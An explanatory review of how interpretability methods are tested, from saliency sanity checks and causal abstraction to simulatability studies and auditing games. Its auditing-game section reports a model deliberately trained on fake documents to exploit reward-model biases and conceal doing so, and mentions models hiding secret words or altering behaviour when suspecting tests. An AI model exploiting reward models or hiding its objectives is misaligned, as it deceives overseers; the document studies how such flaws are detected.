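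An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. Ordinary gradient heatmaps changed considerably. Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same heatmaps even after all the weights were random. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the pictures.

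The heatmaps looked convincing because they followed the outlines in the picture. A simple edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced very similar images. Some other methods were harder to judge by eye because they multiply the gradient by the input, so a bird remained visible in the heatmap of a scrambled network. But the signs of the heatmap's values had become random, so it no longer distinguished evidence for the class from evidence against it.

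The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition for any explanation method. It is far from sufficient. A method that returned the network's weights multiplied by random numbers would also pass, because its output would change when the weights did.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then labelled the features and scored the labels automatically. For the larger models, the trained and random versions often had very similar scores. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

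A random network still passes on information about which word it received. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for the word "bridge", and that feature can get an accurate label, although the network has learned nothing about bridges. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few. The labels may be accurate in both cases, so a high average score doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model learned.

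Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Autoencoders with frozen or restricted random parts scored close to normal ones on the accuracy of their labels (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72). However, one of the strongest of these baselines let each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning.

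Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the features and the fourth found 43%. They mostly missed the rare features, which is a serious weakness if an auditor is looking for unusual behaviour.

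### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in the brain where activity seemed to follow the photographs. It had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks need similar safeguards. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a null hypothesis that the evidence could reject.

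The simplest null hypothesis is that a network with random weights would yield an equally good explanation. Researchers run the whole analysis on the real network and on B random ones, then compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, p = 1/21 ≈ 0.048, so 20 networks are just enough to get below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

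*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes on BERT. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing in every layer, but the test could not distinguish BERT from 100 random versions of it in any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better on BERT than on the random versions only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already in the words and survives random processing. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks were needed for the same reason.

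The choice of null determines what the test can show. In a test of whether Pythia represents the locations of places, the null networks kept the trained word vectors and had random weights everywhere else. A probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. A probe applied after the random layers explained about 38%, while one on the trained model's final layers did clearly better. This is evidence that those layers learned something about geography beyond what was in the word vectors. But even if a probe does better on the trained model than on every random network, it may be detecting information that the model never uses.

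The paper's broader proposal is to define an explanation by the questions it should answer. A question might be what the network outputs for a certain picture, or what it would output if somebody changed one activation. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average difference between the network's answers and the answers that e gives

If several explanations tie for the lowest error, researchers should report all of them. Suppose a network has two neurons that each turn on when a picture has stripes, and it answers "zebra" if either is on. The explanations that it uses only the first neuron, only the second, or both all reproduce every output. Deleting either neuron alone changes no outputs, so a deletion test could wrongly suggest that neither matters. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the first two are equally simple. But if an experimenter turns on either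 neuron by itself for a picture without stripes, the network answers "zebra". Testing each neuron this way rules out both explanations that involve only one neuron.

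## Does a high-level explanation match the computation inside?

An explanation can reproduce every output of a network and still be wrong about the steps in between. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and someone explains that it first computes x + y and then adds z. The network's outputs can't confirm this, because adding y and z first gives the same total. Causal abstraction is a way to test claims about these intermediate steps.

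### Swapping one step of a calculation

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, divide the test into three stages. Researchers first write the explanation as a small causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. For the adding network, the causal model is

S = x + y

output = S + z

They then map each variable to a part of the network, such as a group of neurons in one layer. Finally, they perform the same interchange intervention on the causal model and the network and compare the outputs.

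Take the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), which normally give 6 and 15. In the causal model, moving S from the second run into the first gives (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. To do the same in the network, researchers run it on (4, 5, 6), copy the activations of the neurons mapped to S, and insert them into the run on (1, 2, 3). The network should now output 12. Any other output counts against the explanation, and the number may suggest what is wrong:

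| Output after the swap | Possible reason |
|---|---|
| 6 | The neurons don't affect the answer |
| 9 | They carry only one of the three numbers |
| 15 | They carry all three numbers |

An output of 12 doesn't prove that the neurons carry x + y, because neurons that carry y + z would also give 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. If the second input is (4, 6, 8) instead, neurons that carry x + y would give 13 and neurons that carry y + z would give 15. Researchers therefore need to test many pairs of inputs. If the network and the causal model give the same output for every pair, the neurons play the same role in the network as S does in the causal model.

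Unlike a probe, the swaps also show whether the later layers use the information in these neurons.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences were full of words like "every", "no" and "not". A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of a difficult test set right, and its activations partly matched a causal model that combines the meanings of phrases step by step. A simpler network got 46% right and showed no such match.

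### Right answers from a different computation

A perfect match is rare, so researchers usually report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the causal model agree) / (all swaps tested)

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, show that this can be well below 100% even when a network is right on every input. Their example computes "p and q", where each input is 1 for true or 0 for false. It has two hidden units:

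h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.

| p, q | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.05 | True |
| 1, 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 | False |
| 0, 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.55 | False |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |

All four answers are correct. A natural explanation is that h₁ stores p, h₂ stores q, and the network then combines them. We can test this by using (0, 1) as the main input and replacing the first variable with its value from (1, 0). The causal model then has p = 1 and q = 1, so it outputs "true". The network has h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.5, which add up to only 0.95, so it outputs "false".

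There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, which makes 32 swaps. The network and the causal model give different outputs on six of them, so the accuracy is 26/32 = 81.25%. The explanation fails because each unit also contains a little of the other input, and the network needs those small contributions to exceed 1.

A claim about how a network computes its answer implies something about what would happen if one step came out differently. A swap tests that directly, so the failure is relevant to such a claim even though a sum of 0.95 never occurs when the network runs normally. Someone who only wants to explain the network's ordinary behaviour might still consider the failure unimportant.

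### Training a network to fit the explanation

Geiger and colleagues used this example to introduce interchange intervention training, which adjusts the network until it matches a chosen causal model. The training loss is

loss = sum over pairs of inputs of the difference between the network's output after a swap and the causal model's output after the same swap

One training step slightly changed the "and" network's weights and raised its interchange intervention accuracy from 81.25% to 100% without changing any of its ordinary answers. If the loss reaches zero over all pairs, the causal model is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network.

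They also tested the method on three larger tasks. In one, a handwritten digit determines which of three other digits the network should report. The method matched the causal models better than alternatives such as training on extra examples, and the resulting networks handled new combinations of inputs better. *CAuSE* (2025), a system for explaining classifiers that handle more than one kind of data, also uses interchange intervention training. The paper notes that ordinary imitation would match only the classifier's outputs, while the system aims to match its decision process too.

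This training makes an explanation true by changing the network, as a concept bottleneck does. It therefore can't reveal how an existing network works, although one network can learn to imitate another's internal steps.

### Variables spread over many neurons

In the examples so far, each variable has its own neurons. A network may instead spread several variables over the same neurons. Swapping whole neurons will then fail even if the explanation is correct.

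Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with another network that computes "p and q". Its hidden layer rotates the point (p, q) by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Suppose the main input is (0, 1) and the other is (1, 1). Copying p from the other input into the main one should give "true", but copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is "false". If the researcher first rotates the hidden values back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are p and q. Copying the first coordinate and then restoring the rotation gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, which is "true".

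Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation from data. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) summarises the intervention as rotating both activations, swapping the chosen part and rotating back. For a single direction v of length 1, this amounts to

a_new = a_base + (v · a_source − v · a_base)v

where a_base is the activation for the main input and a_source the activation for the other one. The search looks for the rotation R that minimises

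loss(R) = sum over pairs of cross-entropy(network's output after the swap, causal model's output after the swap)

Cross-entropy is large when the network gives low probability to the output the causal model predicts. The search changes only R, not the network's weights.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that receives four objects and decides whether (w = x) = (y = z), meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The causal model computes the two inner comparisons first. In the first layer, the best rotation reached 100% accuracy, while the best match found by searching over groups of neurons reached 60%. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the same data that the search used, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

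A second experiment shows why even a 100% match needs a closer look. A version of BERT had to judge pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The search found a perfect match for a variable that records whether the first word implies the second. But a further rotation could split this variable into two parts that stored the words themselves, with 97–98% accuracy. The layer seems to store the two words separately, and the comparison may happen later. A similar split failed (51%) in the network that compared objects, so that network had apparently already computed the comparison.

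*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) reports that a 2023 study by Wu and others extended the method to large language models. The study examined how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) put the accuracy at around 85%, even in tests that differed substantially from the data used for the search. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applied the method to Llama and concluded that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, which repeat as the months do.

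### Dormant pathways

A search for any direction that changes the output in the right way may find one that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third unit carries x to the output. The first also contains x but is not connected to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

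Suppose the main input is 1 and the other is 5. Swapping h₃ gives an output of 5, as it should. But a swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores h₃, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The difference in the disconnected unit has activated the dormant one, so the intervention has created a pathway that the network does not normally use.

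Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands something to the other person, so the right answer is "Mary". The model has to use the order of the names, and distributed alignment search found two directions that seem to represent it, one among the neurons of a single layer and one in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. Makelov and colleagues then removed the part of each direction that can't directly affect later computation. The shift below is the share of the model's preference for the right name that a swap removed, so a shift above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

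| Direction | Shift | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Layer's neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Layer's neurons, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, while the one among the neurons lost most of it. Swapping all of that layer's neurons at once also didn't move the model towards the wrong name (−8%), which suggests that the layer doesn't normally carry this signal. Such directions are probably common, because the layer has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation don't affect later layers.

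Wu and colleagues reply that researchers have failed to find anything if a swap changes only 4% of predictions, since the model gets about 92% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Several parts of a model often contribute to the same signal, so one part can matter even if swapping it alone doesn't change the prediction.

Wu and colleagues also object to the test. The true direction in the three-unit network is (0, 0, 1), and removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that a swap along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction that carries the signal would fail the test. But Makelov and colleagues define a swap using a direction of length 1, and this remainder is shorter. With the remainder rescaled to length 1, the swap gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the true direction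 passes. The misleading direction also passes, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same remainder up to length. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in such a small network, because rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions. The distinction is more meaningful in GPT-2, where a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

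In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned a direction from a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. Wu and colleagues' most practical criticism is that such a direction could fit a causal model that only returns the other input's answer, and would probably not work for other facts. They recommend learning a direction from many examples and testing it on different ones.

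### When the mapping does the network's work

Networks may not store every variable along straight directions, so researchers have reason to consider mappings more flexible than rotations. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that with no restriction on the mapping, almost any algorithm for a task matches almost any network that solves it.

Two of their assumptions explain why: each layer's activation preserves enough information to identify the input exactly, and every possible output has some activation in each layer that produces it. A sufficiently complex mapping can then work out which inputs the activations came from, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose an activation that produces this answer. The match would be perfect even though the mapping, rather than the model, had carried out the algorithm.

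The theorem only shows that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They used the task with the two names and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The causal model had one variable, the order of the names. With a non-linear mapping, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100% for models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping matched it to the causal model almost perfectly at every stage of training.

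Linear mappings approached a perfect match only when the model had been fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's success at the task. This makes them more informative, but they can still pick up accidental structure. When Geiger and colleagues tested their rotation search on random networks in 2023, it gained nothing in small ones, but its accuracy rose in networks with far more hidden neurons than inputs, because large random networks contain more of this structure.

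Testing a mapping on new examples gives some protection against memorisation. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear mapping scored poorly, which showed that it had partly memorised the names. They give no general rule for how complex a mapping should be, though, and the same difficulty arises with probes. Control tasks can expose this problem in both mappings and probes, but they don't reveal how the network stores its variables.

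### Linear mappings can be misled too

Later work weakened the hope that linear mappings would be safe. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) deliberately tested a false explanation of Pythia-1b, that the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Under this rule, which contradicts English grammar, "The man next to the counter" would continue with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". Yet swapping "gender" using a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates strongly changed the model's preference between singular and plural verbs.

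The mapping connected two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes male from female subjects and one that changes the verb. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It resembles a dormant pathway, but both directions can be connected and active in normal use, so removing a disconnected part would not always expose it. Sutter and colleagues proved that such a linear mapping exists whenever the inputs are separated clearly enough along the first direction, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

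False explanations are harder to recognise in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and others, 2025) than when they concern gender and verbs. One task is to locate a "carry the one" variable in a language model that adds two-digit numbers. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, while 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the model uses this variable, moving its "no carry" value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but researchers could not find the variable using rotations.

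The slightly more flexible mapping found a carry signal that controlled the answers, most effectively in layer 20. To check whether the model needs this signal, the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the mapping had used. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. They could also use the signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would never do. The deletion test doesn't completely rule out that the model uses these dimensions, because other parts of the model might have compensated. Llama could also have a carry variable elsewhere.

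Another check is to see where the activations from ordinary inputs lie. Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the output at each. For a real feature, the subject's grammatical number, sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs. For the gender feature, all the sentences lay in the singular region, and the direction that separated men from women was at right angles to the one that changed the verb. An intervention can therefore reliably control an output without using the information that normally determines it.

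### Several explanations for one network

A correct match may not be the only one. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Méloux and others in which many different algorithms fit the same network. Some matching explanations differ only in their level of detail. In Geiger and colleagues' experiment with pairs of objects, a causal model with both inner comparisons and one with only the left comparison each reached 99% in a larger version of the network. The two models are compatible because the second leaves the right comparison to the final step.

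Other cases have no obvious answer. Wu and colleagues give the example of a network that computes x − x + x. It returns x, but one could describe either positive term as copying the input while the other two terms cancel out. By contrast, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that any circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, one that is perfectly faithful but gives the reader no new information.

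A high score is therefore more impressive if the explanation is specific. For the adding network, the explanation "it computes x + y + z and outputs the result" doesn't specify the order of the additions, so it will pass every swap if the researcher chooses a large enough part of the network.

### Explanations that cover some inputs

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. Up to the fourth layer, swapping activations between inputs could transfer each number separately. By the eleventh, only the complete sum fitted. In between, x + y fitted better than the other partial sums, probably because the model processes text from left to right, so z isn't available when it processes y. But no specific explanation fitted every input in these layers.

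If 70% of swaps succeed, the explanation might be right for most inputs or misleading for all of them. Pîslar and colleagues therefore assign different explanations to different inputs. For example, a combined causal model could claim that the network adds x and y first for some sums, and y and z first for others. Inputs that no specific explanation fits go to the trivial one, which only claims that the network computes the answer. The strength of the combination is

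strength = 1 − (share of inputs assigned to the trivial explanation)

The researchers first choose a minimum interchange intervention accuracy. For each explanation, their method collects as many inputs as it can without letting accuracy fall below that minimum. It then keeps the largest group and repeats the process with the remaining inputs.

They also tested this on GPT-2 Small trained to evaluate 64 logical expressions, such as "not (not X and Y)". In one comparison, single explanations covered at most 50% of the expressions with perfect accuracy, while a combination covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%. When the required accuracy was 80%, single explanations covered every expression, so combining them didn't help.

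The groups show where an explanation holds, which an average score can't. But the method forms them based on which swaps succeeded, so some of the extra coverage may come from selection. The method also doesn't explain why the network would treat two similar expressions differently. A rule that predicted the right group for expressions not used to form the groups would be much better evidence that the network switches between methods.

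## Do these explanations help anyone predict or audit a model?

A correct account of a network's computation can still be useless to a reader, for example because it lists thousands of neurons. So researchers also test what readers can do with an explanation. In two common tests, readers try to predict what the model will do or to find a flaw that somebody has hidden in it.

### People and their stand-ins

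*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which the reader predicts the model's output, from counterfactual simulation, in which the reader is given the output and predicts how the model would respond to a changed input. For example, if a network answers "zebra" and the explanation cites stripes, the reader should expect the answer to change if someone paints out the stripes. An explanation that merely reveals the original answer is less likely to help with counterfactual simulation, because the reader already knows that answer.

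Both tests need a baseline, since people can often guess what a model will do without an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore uses a two-phase experiment to check whether human users and language models predict a model's behavior better after reading its explanations.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested attribution methods, the family that includes heatmaps, in three realistic scenarios with 1,150 participants, many more than in most studies. How much a method helped people understand the system varied widely between scenarios, so success in one is weak evidence that it will help in another. Colin and colleagues conclude that people need different kinds of information as well as better heatmaps. Concepts might provide that information, but the study didn't test them, and the volunteers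 who rated FaCT's concepts didn't use them to predict anything.

Experiments with people are expensive, so some researchers now have language models read the explanations instead. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined how much these language models rely on the explanations. The models being explained were text classifiers, including one that assigns people to occupations such as dentist or surgeon. A language model, called the simulator, received information about a classifier and predicted its answers on new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of these texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would match it 50% of the time.

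Explanations only slightly improved the predictions of three of the four simulators. On several datasets, a simulator given only a task description and the class names matched the classifier over 70% of the time. The classifier was wrong on half the examples, so even a simulator that matched all its correct predictions would have to reproduce 40% of its errors to reach 70% (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Presumably the same texts mislead both models.

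The quality of an explanation often made little difference to the simulator's score. For the class "dentist", one method produced a concept described by words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", which counted against the class. A sparse autoencoder produced one described by "Dentistry" and "teeth", which counted in favour of it. Yet the simulator averaged 71.2% with both methods. Poché and colleagues suspect that simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves. This would fit with the finding that explanations helped most when the task was hard, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance. Telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse.

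An earlier version of the test replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_1" to try to block this shortcut. To check whether that works, Poché and colleagues added an explanation that only names the predicted class, for example by linking "Class_0" to "surgeon". This explanation contains no information about how the classifier decides, but it beat every real concept method because it revealed what the labels meant. They recommend including this kind of baseline in every such comparison and testing more of the classifier's errors.

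### Auditing games

Explanations may matter more when a model conceals something. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, and investigators try to identify it. Marks and colleagues built one such model in 2025, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of it to test whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs) help an investigator.

The target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to pursue high scores from reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its training texts included fake documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a bias toward chocolate in recipes and a bias against advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this.

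The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the original game. It could question the target, and in different runs it also had an NLA, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a search tool for the training data or some combination of these. To win, it had to discover that the target had learned about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that the target tended to add chocolate.

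Agents with an NLA could find this root cause without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and read the NLA's explanations of the response, some of which described the chocolate as an example of "known reward model biases". The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any combination.

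But the NLA did not help agents that could search only the pretraining texts, which contained the fake documents. Those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. They did better than agents with access to all the data, which tended to search data from the later stages of training, where they expected the problem to originate.

The SAE revealed individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the general idea of reward-model bias. This may be because its training data contained none of the fake documents. In earlier work by Bricken and others, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target and failed with one trained without the documents. The NLA's training texts didn't include the documents either, but the NLA started as a copy of the target, which had learned from them.

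Some choices in the experiment may have favoured the NLA. The researchers trained both tools on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have that information. An NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never reward models. The researchers also added a grading rule that credited evidence from the target's internals, because the old rules had undervalued it. This change probably benefits agents that can read internals. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found.

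### Behaviour that nobody implanted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, report that tools for reading activations have given investigators a clear advantage in several tests with implanted flaws, including AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark of models with hidden behaviours. They wanted to know whether the tools also help to explain what models do without such training. To find out, they built CHIVE, which stands for "Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits". For the evaluation, it works in four steps:

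1. **Sample:** run the model on 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen:** have Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour.
3. **Investigate:** have an agent edit the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways and collect 30 new responses each time. A separate model answers the same yes-or-no question about every response.
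4. **Verify:** have a judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and keep only the investigations with high scores.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also led to the error, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma had apparently relied on what the names suggested instead of working through the arithmetic.

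Karvonen and colleagues turned each investigation into up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out cases in between because chance could easily have decided the label. Renaming the parameters changed the error rate by 25/30, or about 83 points, so that claim is true. The false claims are plausible too, because the agent had chosen to try those edits. The labels come from measured responses, so they can be right even if the agent's explanation is wrong.

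The researchers removed claims with vague mechanisms, effects they could not reproduce, or edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B. Another language model then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline, it saw only the claim and the original transcript. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. It couldn't test edits or steer the model the claim was about, because that would have come close to running the experiment that produced the label.

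The scores below are for Gemma. They give the probability that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5:

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

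None of the tools improved on the transcript, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions much worse. The results for Qwen3-8B were similar. Changing the number of tool calls or tokens per call didn't help Opus 4.8. The difference from the baseline stayed between −0.012 and +0.004 and was not distinguishable from zero at any setting. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. Poor use of the tools is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

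The tools did change individual predictions. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

In one case from an earlier run, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. When given only the transcript, it had identified that setting as the only place "xqc" appeared.

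In another case, the NLA's explanations corrected the predictor's account of why Gemma had made an error. Gemma had wrongly described a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, and the predictor at first attributed this to the surrounding text. The explanations repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation but nothing specific to that text, which suggested a memorised association. Gemma did give the same wrong description when shown the code by itself.

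### Why the tests disagree

An implanted flaw often leaves an obvious trace, because it makes the model represent something the prompt doesn't mention. If a model's activations represent reward models while it writes an omelette recipe, an auditor has found something suspicious without working out what causes what. When models were trained to hide a secret word, one successful strategy for finding it was to look for active concepts that appeared nowhere in the text.

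The causes in CHIVE are usually visible, as with the parameters called "max" and "min", and the question is whether those names led to the error. The tools' outputs almost always described both the behaviour and the feature that the edit would change, but they rarely connected the two. For 479 true claims about Gemma, the NLA explanations given to the predictor stated the causal relationship in only three cases (0.6%).

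Weaker hints were more common. A judge found at least one for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. But adding these hints to the prediction from the transcript raised its score by only 0.001, so most of them repeated what a reader could already see.

The investigators also had different tasks. In the auditing game, the agent could question the target and look for an unknown flaw, while the predictor in CHIVE had to judge a specific claim without running any tests. People who use NLAs often recommend them for suggesting hypotheses, which CHIVE doesn't measure directly. So Karvonen and colleagues revisited four case studies from the original NLA work, including the model that answered in Russian and the one that ignored a faulty calculator. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and had them guess the cause. For every behaviour, the cause the NLA had revealed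 was among each model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the faulty calculator, it was always the first guess.

The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, so they may have included hints, and four cases are very few. But if a language model can usually guess the cause from the behaviour, auditors need more help checking hypotheses than thinking of them.

Neither test closely resembles the uses developers care about most, such as finding out whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. That suspicion isn't in the prompt, so an auditor can't delete it and compare the results. Karvonen and colleagues accept that CHIVE is only a substitute for such cases, but argue that failure on it is a bad sign for harder ones. Auditing games are also imperfect substitutes, because their results can vary considerably with how the researchers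 implanted the flaw.

### Training models to predict behaviour

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model one of its own transcripts and a claim about an edit, and trained it to answer "Yes" or "No". They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims based on investigations by Claude Opus, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 40,368 claims based on its own investigations. The larger model's improvement therefore couldn't come from copying a stronger investigator.

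The researchers then tested both models on something they had not trained them to do. A prompt contained a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion about the right answer, and the model had to judge whether it would have answered differently without it. Some prompts were exam questions, and others asked whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly. The table shows how often the models answered "Yes" before and after training:

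| Model and type of question | Hint had changed the answer | Hint had made little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, online posts | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, online posts | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, exam questions | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B named the hint as the cause almost every time, so its answers were useless. After training, it could distinguish hints that had mattered from those that hadn't, especially for the online posts. The larger model also improved, but it still missed more than half of the hints that had mattered. On new CHIVE claims, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's score on the same transcripts. This was also true for conversations from a different source, an automated tool that puts models in risky scenarios.

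The improvement doesn't seem to come from introspection. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and on claims about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. A model with privileged access to its own internal states should have predicted itself better. An earlier study did find such an advantage for the same two models in a narrower test with hints, so Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage might be fragile or need more training data to appear.

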